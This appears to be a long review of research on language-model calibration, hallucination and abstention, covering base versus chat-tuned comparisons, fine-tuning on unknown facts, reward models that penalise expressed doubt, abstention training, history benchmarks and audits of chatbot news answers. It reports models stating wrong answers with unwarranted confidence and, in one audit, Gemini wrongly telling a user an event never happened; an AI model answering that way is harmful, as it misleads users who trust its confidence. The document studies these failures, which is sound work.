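Starting a new conversation can make the final answer worse when the user is right. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. Whenever an answer changed during a conversation, the system asked the question twice more in new conversations, in different words, and gave an answer only if the two replies matched. The rule reduced the number of persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate test where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to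 none, because the new conversations did not include the correction.

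## Comparisons of models before and after chat tuning

Researchers compare a base model with a chat-tuned version of the same model to learn which faults come from the original training on text and which come from tuning. Most people use chat-tuned models, but testing only those models cannot separate the two sources.

Chat tuning could make a model overconfident by one measure but not by another. Suppose a model gives 1848 as the founding year of an imaginary town. It might assign a 50% probability to the tokens for 1848 but reply "90%" when asked how sure it is. If the prompt allows "I don't know", it might or might not abstain. Tuning can change any one of these without changing the others.

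### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known comparison is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4, before and after tuning, on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. It recorded the probability the model gave each answer, A to D, grouped similar probabilities together, and checked how often the answers in each group were right. The probabilities matched the accuracy closely before tuning, but much less closely afterward.

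Tuning had not made GPT-4 less accurate, however. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried. On TruthfulQA, which tempts models to repeat popular falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the tuned model was far better. (OpenAI did not check whether the tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions.)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied whether Anthropic's base models could predict their own correctness. In one method, the model proposes an answer and is then given the question again with that answer and the options "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and for short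 answers it improved further when the prompt also included other answers the model had given to the same question.

The second method predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. The team sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the predictions of a model with 52 billion parameters were well calibrated and separated questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86. The predictions transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for guessing the last word of a passage, where the model predicted failure for almost every passage.

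Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model that had been through preference training. It looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a model that had given one option 97% and three others 1% each would give the first about 68%. The options keep the same order, so the model still picks the same answer. In this case, tuning had mostly exaggerated the model's preferences without destroying the information in them. The researchers warn that heavier training might do damage that changing the temperature can't undo.

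### Six open models before and after tuning

Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in every prediction and 70% of them are right, its error is 20 percentage points.

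*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) calculates this error on MMLU for six open models and their base versions. Each cell in the table gives the base model's error, then the tuned model's error in its normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probabilities | Calibration error, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
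| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 7 → 17 points | 35 → 51 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 6 → 11 points | 17 → 41 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 4 → 24 points | 45 → 65 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 4 → 14 points | 40 → 68 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 6 → 42 points | 46 → 71 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 10 → 25 points | 52 → 68 points |

After chat tuning, accuracy rose for every model, but both kinds of calibration became worse. Calibration on token probabilities worsened by amounts ranging from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 points for the smaller Gemma.

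The team also ran the tuned models without the special markers of the chat format. The tuned models' average calibration error was still 13.1 points higher than that of the base models, and using the markers raised it by only another 2.7 points. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in the models' parameters.

Stated percentages were poorly calibrated even in the base models, and tuning made them worse. These errors look especially large because the team showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that states high confidence in every option gets a very large error. A user who asks only about the model's chosen answer might see a smaller gap.

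In another test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the tuned model's own reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the model had to choose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the calibration error by 18 points for percentages and 26 points for phrases. Developers can easily make this change, but it also lowers the model's confidence in correct answers.

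### Confidence in short factual answers

MMLU questions come with a list of possible answers, but someone asking for a founding year usually does not provide one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore tested open-ended questions, including those in TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and had another model group them by meaning. They used the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, for instance, answers that appear in 35 of the 50 replies are right about 70% of the time.

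More than 650 tests covered models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were as well calibrated as large ones. Many chat-tuned models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. If a base model answers "1848" in seven out of ten replies to the same question, 70% is a fair estimate of the chance that 1848 is right, but for a chat-tuned model that estimate may be too high.

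Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference much as Kalai and colleagues do, by arguing that a miscalibrated model could still reduce its training penalty. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the average penalty for predicting whether the top answer is right from about 0.70 to 0.67. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce the penalty.

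A real model can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before it writes the first word, how its possible answers are distributed. That is easier for a simple factual question than for a multi-step mathematics problem, and base models indeed became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. The explanation is incomplete, because the team has proved only weaker versions of some of its steps. Still, it predicts that tuning a model to imitate example responses need not harm calibration, because this uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, whereas preference training rewards something else.

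Results from three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fit the prediction. The base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also been through preference training. This evidence covers only one family of small models, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two training stages because they compared base models with fully tuned ones.

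### Examples that state facts the base model never learned

Even if imitating example responses preserves calibration, it may still cause errors. An example can state a fact that the base model never learned, and researchers have long suspected that training on such examples teaches a model to answer regardless of whether it has learned the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first asked it simple questions about people, places and works, such as who founded an organisation. Each question appeared in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, the team took the greedy answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

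- Highly known (24% of facts): the greedy answer was always right.
- Maybe known (23%): the greedy answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known (17%): the greedy answer was never right, but at least one sample was.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong. For example, the reference answer for the location of a place called Benedict is Hubbard County, and the model gave states such as Louisiana and New Mexico.

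The team then trained each copy of the model on the same number of examples, all from a single group, and tested it on other questions. They recorded accuracy at its peak, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, and again after 50 passes, by which time the model could reproduce every example.

| Facts used in training | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on highly known facts |
|---|---|---|
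| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. The best training examples were facts the model only sometimes got right, perhaps because they gave it practice in recalling facts it had partly learned.

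Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple equation described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. When half the training set was unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that the training examples did not include.

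Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of answering without knowledge. A later experiment by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favours a different explanation. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the main test, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points. There was no such fall when the training set contained only known facts.

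They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". All the facts were new to the model, so both sets should teach a habit of answering to the same degree. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 points with the random labels. Names that were partly random fell in between. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece seems to disturb what the model has stored about places with similar names, such as Milan, and can push its answers about them towards Greece.

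If interference is the main cause, developers can reduce it without removing new facts from the examples. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from an earlier copy's predictions. This cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning set, the penalty cut the loss from peak accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

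Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a related problem using invented people with four attributes, including birth year and university. The model had learned some of these people's details in earlier training. When all the tuning examples about one attribute were new to the model, its accuracy on familiar people fell by more than half for that attribute and also fell for other attributes. The drops were much smaller when some of the examples about that attribute were familiar. In the models that lost the most accuracy, attention to the person's name was also weaker when producing an answer, which would make it easier to confuse one person's details with another's.

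These experiments explain how tuning can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. They provide less evidence on whether tuning makes a model guess when it would otherwise have abstained, because the tests measured accuracy on known facts and the examples always gave an answer. A habit of guessing could still affect the model's answers about facts it never learned, such as an obscure founding year.

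### Raters and reward models that penalise doubt

Preference training can discourage expressions of doubt if people or reward models give lower scores to replies that contain them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with a phrase expressing certainty and −1.86 for statements with a phrase expressing doubt. The study also compared replies that human raters had chosen with those they had rejected, and found that the raters were biased against expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty.

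So a model can score well by leaving out "I'm not sure" and simply stating "Settlers founded the town in 1848", without stressing its certainty. If the date is wrong, the result is a confident error. The same study found that models used more expressions of certainty than of doubt after preference training, whereas base models and models trained only on example responses did the opposite.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar change in confidence figures. It used CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, to compare models before and after preference training. Their stated confidence covered a wide range before this training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. The models had already been trained on example responses, so the change came from the preference stage. Both studies used models and reward models from 2024 or earlier, and developers who now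 reward abstention may get different results.

### Training models to abstain

The same tools can teach a model to abstain if the examples or rewards are different. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of their training set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when the examples gave the real answers. Long training also no longer did much harm, probably because the model had no new facts to learn.

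*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) used rewards instead of examples. The researchers started with Qwen3-14B, a chat-tuned model, and stated a threshold $t$ in each prompt. A correct answer earned $1-t$ points, a wrong one lost $t$, and abstention earned 0, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above $t$. At a threshold of 0.85, this is equivalent to an error penalty of about 5.7 points when a correct answer earns 1 point.

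During training, the model wrote responses to each question in groups of eight, and the procedure made a response more likely if it scored above the average of the others in its group. The team tried four versions of this training, which differed in group size, thresholds and rewards, and ran each three times.

They also tested two systems that leave the answering model unchanged and decide whether to show its answer. One used P(True), which they recalibrated on 500 questions. The other used a selector, a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers to predict which were likely to be right. The table gives averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reward training.

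| System | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Four reward-trained versions | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | 10.0–23.4% | 48.5–58.5% |
| Original model with P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Original model with trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

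Reward training taught the model to abstain, but it also greatly reduced the number of correct answers. The version with the lowest error rate cut wrong answers from about 34 per 100 TriviaQA questions to 6, while correct answers fell from 45 to 22. The selector did better, with about 26 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. The differences between the four reward-trained versions were inconclusive, since a change that helped in one run often hurt in another.

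The stated threshold also had little effect on how often the reward-trained model answered. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that one version answered fell by only 2 percentage points. The share changed by about the same amount for a version trained with rewards that did not depend on the threshold. Terven and colleagues suggest one possible reason. If all eight responses to a question are answers, raising the threshold lowers every score equally, so the differences between the scores stay the same. The model must sometimes abstain during training to learn that abstaining can earn a higher score.

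On NQ-Open, the second set of factual questions, every system had an average score below zero, so always abstaining would have scored better. The reported error rates are somewhat too high because the grading software required answers to match a reference answer. A hand check of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the software had marked wrong. The check covered selected cases, so it cannot give an overall error rate. Correcting the grades for those cases did not show that any system did better than always abstaining.

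In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues tested whether rewards cause guessing by changing the rewards during training, as Naboulsi had called for. They trained some copies of three models with one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, and other copies with a penalty for errors. When the test deducted points for errors, the copies trained without a penalty scored lower than those trained with one in every case, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This is direct evidence for the theory, though only for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

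### Components that push towards answering or abstaining

A model that can learn to abstain on the right questions must contain some signal that distinguishes them from other questions. Researchers have looked for that signal inside chat-tuned models. Some have found groups of components that recognise named people and things, and that can cause false answers when they misfire. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked instead for components that affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

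They studied ten chat-tuned models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The researchers looked at the scores $z$ behind the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They compared the best score for a token that could begin an abstention, such as the first word of "Unsure", with the best score for any other token:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. This matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

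The test questions came from three collections that contain unanswerable questions. One has open questions with no definite answer, and the other two supply passages, some of which lack the information needed to answer. On average, $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models often answered a question despite having information that something was wrong with it.

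To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which carries information from one token to another, and to each block that processes tokens separately. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure to open all the gates or to close them all. Components mattered to the decision if their gates did not move in the direction of this pressure. These made up a median of 5.2% of all components.

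Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers of the model, and those that promoted abstention in later ones. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention components by up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering components had the opposite effect. Multiplying their output by 10 almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but the models still answered some unanswerable questions when the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention components by 1,000.

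Removing the abstention components made the models answer more, as expected, with 17.1% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changing the other way. But removing the answering components also made the models answer more. It left $\Delta$ much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so besides pushing towards an answer, these components also seem to carry information about whether the question has one.

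A small program that used the activity of the selected components made decisions with accuracy 12.2 points higher than the models' own, and it cut mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two collections it had not been trained on. Combining the signals can reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas amplifying a component reduces one kind but increases the other.

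The findings apply less directly to narrow trivia. A question about a small town's founding year is answerable even if the model never learned the answer, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. They also did not test base models, so they cannot say whether tuning created these components or used existing ones.

### Fewer wrong answers with worse calibration

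Tuning can make calibration worse and still reduce wrong answers, because the number of wrong answers depends on which questions the model answers. Suppose a base model gives its best guess a probability of 70% on 50 questions and 10% on another 50. It is right on 35 of the first group and 5 of the second, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it gives 60 wrong answers if it answers every question.

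Now suppose that tuning teaches the model to abstain on the second group and raises its confidence on the first to 95%. It still gets 35 of the 50 questions in the first group right, or 70%, so its confidence is 25 points too high, but it gives only 15 wrong answers. The tuned model would be better for a user who wants few errors but worse for one who relies on the confidence figure.

Good abstention requires a sensible cut-off and a signal that ranks answers that are likely to be correct above those that are not. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, recalibrating P(True) did not change its ranking of the answers, but it changed which ones were above the threshold. With the original scores, the filter let through answers to 71.0% of TriviaQA questions, and 35.7% of those were wrong. After recalibration, it let through 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Reducing errors further while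 answering the same share of questions required a better ranking, which the trained selector provided.

Whether chat tuning increases or reduces errors depends on what developers reward and which errors a test counts. GPT-4 repeated fewer popular falsehoods after tuning, and the tuned Llama model in the reversed-question experiment contradicted itself less often than an earlier base model. But in Naboulsi's tests, tuned models invented more citations than base models did. A developer can also reduce wrong answers by making a model abstain more often, so a fair comparison has to count the correct answers that the model no longer gives.

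## Tests in history and other specialised fields, and how far users trust the answers

Benchmarks such as SimpleQA grade replies to short questions against known answers. A person looking into local history or a voting deadline has no known answer to check against and must decide whether to believe a reply, which may come from the model's memory, a web page or both.

### The Seshat test of world history

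The Seshat Global History Databank records what scholars know about past societies, mostly between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned about 36,000 of its entries, on some 600 societies, into multiple-choice questions. A question might be whether a particular kingdom had writing in a particular period, with the options "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred options apply when direct evidence is sparse but indirect evidence supports an answer, so choosing correctly depends on how good the evidence is as well as what it suggests.

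The team tested seven chat-tuned models in August 2024. It told them to answer as history experts, showed them four worked examples and asked them to reason before choosing an answer. It did not give them the option of answering "I don't know".

"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could get 47% by always choosing it. The team therefore reported balanced accuracy, which gives the four answers equal weight:

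$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions whose correct answer is option $k$, and $c_k$ is how many of those the model gets right. Always answering "present" scores 25%, the same as random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best with 46.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst with 33.6%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page reports plain accuracy instead, by which GPT-4 Turbo gets about 53%, only six points more than always answering "present".

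When the researchers counted only the "present" and "absent" categories, the best score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The distinction between known and inferred facts therefore does not explain all of the difficulty.

GPT-4 Turbo's regional scores give little support to a remark by Peter Turchin, one of the researchers, in Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* He says that models are especially limited on societies outside North America and Western Europe. GPT-4 Turbo scored 44.4% on Europe, lower than on five of the other seven regions, including Latin America (49.2%). It scored lower than that only on sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%) and Oceania (38.0%).

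Surprisingly, GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE but 38.7% on questions about the years after 1500 CE, even though far more documents exist from the later period. One possible reason is that questions about very early societies are easier to answer from general knowledge. For example, a Neolithic village is unlikely to have had professional judges.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but they did not give the test to any people. The scores measure how often the models' answers matched the databank. Outside experts had reviewed 14,000 of the entries, and the team expected a review of the rest to change less than 5% of them.

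### History tests from 2026

GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 46% on Seshat, had scored 95.8% on multiple-choice questions in high-school world history. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, found similar drops across five history benchmarks. Scores fell when the questions moved from Western to global history, when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, and when the questions were unlikely to have been in their training data.

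Harder tests now require more than recall. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, with an average of about 27 grading criteria for each. Scores on such questions depend on both knowledge and the ability to weigh evidence, so users can't infer from them how often a model gets a date wrong. It is also unclear how much written reasoning helps with history. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 review, found no systematic comparison of reasoning models with other models on historical tasks.

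### Three wrong answers about presidents and films

An informal test from August 2025 gives a closer look at individual mistakes. The writer of Gizmodo's *Why AI Shouldn’t Replace Historians Anytime Soon* collects records of the films that US presidents watched in office, and asked several chatbots what particular presidents had watched on seven dates. These were three of the wrong answers:

| President and date | Chatbot's answer | Correct film and source | What probably went wrong |
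|---|---|---|---|
| Woodrow Wilson, 6 March 1917 | Copilot: *The Birth of a Nation* | *The Crisis*, according to Andrew Erish's 2012 book on the producer William Selig | Copilot named the most famous film that Wilson watched in office, which he saw in 1915 |
| Richard Nixon, 12 February 1971 | Perplexity: *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* | *The Great Chase*, according to Mark Feeney's *Nixon at the Movies* | Perplexity linked to Feeney's list, which gives its answer for the same day in 1972 |
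| Ronald Reagan, 15 June 1985 | Copilot: *Rambo: First Blood Part II* | *The Lion in Winter*, according to the Reagan Library | Copilot linked to a website that says only that *Rambo* led the box office that day |

The Wilson answer looks like a guess from memory that replaced an obscure fact with a well-known one. The other two answers came from misreading web pages. Perplexity found the right list but took the film from the wrong year.

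More searching helped, but not reliably. Copilot's quick mode got none of the seven films right. Its Deep Research mode, which can spend up to ten minutes on a question, got three right and three wrong, and reported that it had no answer for the other. It also added errors around its correct answers. After correctly naming *The Lion in Winter*, it listed other films Reagan supposedly watched that month, including *The Natural* on 22 June, when he actually watched *MacKenna's Gold*.

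Seven questions are too few to rank the chatbots, and the writer says the tests weren't scientific. They are useful because someone who already had the records could trace each mistake.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest international audit of this kind, covers news rather than history. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC recruited 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries for it. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions from real audiences, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible.

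Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 replies on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, and context. For each criterion, they rated a reply as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

| Replies with a significant issue | Share |
|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

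A true reply could count towards the 45% if its link did not support it, so the figure is not a rate of false answers. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its replies and the other three assistants in 15% to 24%, but all four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22%. The judges also had a stake in the outcome, since the broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences and object to how the assistants use their reporting.

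Replies about simple, stable facts had the fewest problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of replies about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of replies about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). The report cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots gave no answer to 31% of questions about the news in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later, as they adopted web search. NewsGuard linked this change to a rise in false information. Search can therefore help chatbots answer correctly, but it can also lead them to answer when declining would have protected the user.

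Some replies not only expressed no doubt but also wrongly corrected the user. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

The BBC had run a smaller audit six months earlier. Between the two audits, the share of replies with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were small (362 and 237 replies), and the first audit had used paid versions of some assistants.

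### Audits of newer assistants

In January 2026, a Polish research body presented a replication of the broadcasters' audit. Its results were similar to those from other countries, Markowska reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). The EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

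The British charity Full Fact has since tested chatbots for inconsistency as well as error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and labelled the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around sensitive subjects such as asylum.

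TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Some of their answers changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

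Two audits of AI answers about the US midterm elections found very different error rates. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools. In October, 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error. The evaluation company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight models, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026).

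Both organisations counted answers with at least one error, so the wording of the measure does not explain the gap. Different questions or stricter graders might explain it, but the news agency that reported Forum AI's figure did not give the number of questions or the scoring method. The 5.1% is easier to interpret, though error rates varied widely by topic and chatbot. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or out of date. Claude gave such answers one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a programming interface. The researchers replied that they had compared this with the ordinary website and found similar results.

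Voting deadlines resemble narrow trivia in that they differ between states and change between elections. When Forum AI asked for the deadline to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 3 November, which was election day, but the deadline was a week earlier.

Chatbots do better with falsehoods that many people have already debunked. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly rejected the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But journalists and fact-checkers write about prominent propaganda, and probably nobody has published a correction of a small town's founding date.

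### Errors of memory and errors of reading

When an assistant searches the web, a wrong answer may come from the model's memory, a bad page, or a good page that the model misread. Outsiders usually have to infer which, but the audits contain some fairly clear cases.

| Probable cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Outdated memory | In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, a month after his death. One of its two links went to Wikipedia's page about the broadcaster Yle. |
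| Outdated page | Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. |
| Misread page | Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to fentanyl-related goods. The White House page it cited presents the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. |
| Faulty calculation | Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 that ran to 1 August, so its answer included an extra day. |

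Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death, citing the same Wikipedia page for both, so its answer does not fit neatly into any row. It seems to have added the date from the page without correcting the outdated claim that he was still pope.

A reader who opens the link can tell if the page is out of date or the model misread it. An error from the model's memory is harder to trace because the link may have nothing to do with the claim, though that mismatch is a warning sign. The small-boats figure would take the most work to check, since it appears on no official page and the reader would have to reconstruct the subtraction.

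### What people believe about the answers

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they open the links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Which?'s *Can you trust AI* reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults, in which about half of those who used AI trusted its information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Among frequent users, the share was two thirds. The survey can't show whether frequent use builds trust or people who trust chatbots use them more.

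While surveys record a general attitude, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in particular answers with the model's own to find out whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one. According to UC Irvine (2025), they studied two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think they know, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and models separate right answers from wrong ones.

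A small invented example shows how the gaps work. A model answers four questions, two of them correctly, and a reader sees only its explanations:

| Answer | Model's internal confidence | Reader's confidence, plain wording | Reader's confidence, wording that reflects doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong | 40% | 80% | 45% |
| Wrong | 30% | 80% | 40% |
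| Average | 60% | 80% | 62.5% |

With plain wording, the calibration gap is 20 points. There is also a discrimination gap, because the model's figures are higher for both right answers than for both wrong ones, while the reader rates all four the same. Both gaps shrink if the explanations of the last two answers are worded to show doubt.

In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

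This is good evidence that readers respond to expressed doubt, but the doubt helps only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. On SimpleQA Verified, the confidence percentages that models stated were no better than chance at identifying errors. Wording based on those percentages could make readers doubt correct answers as often as wrong ones.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that users follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

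### Checking what Eisenhower watched on 11 August 1954

Suppose a chatbot has told a reader that President Eisenhower watched the thriller *Suddenly* on 11 August 1954. Copilot's Deep Research mode gave Gizmodo this answer in a report of more than 3,500 words. In the same test, the chatbots' answers to this question varied:

| Chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|
| Copilot, quick mode | *The Unconquered* |
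| Copilot, Deep Research | *Suddenly* |
| Perplexity | *Suddenly* |
| ChatGPT | Found no record of a film |
| Gemini | No answer |
| Grok, after a request to think harder | *River of No Return* |

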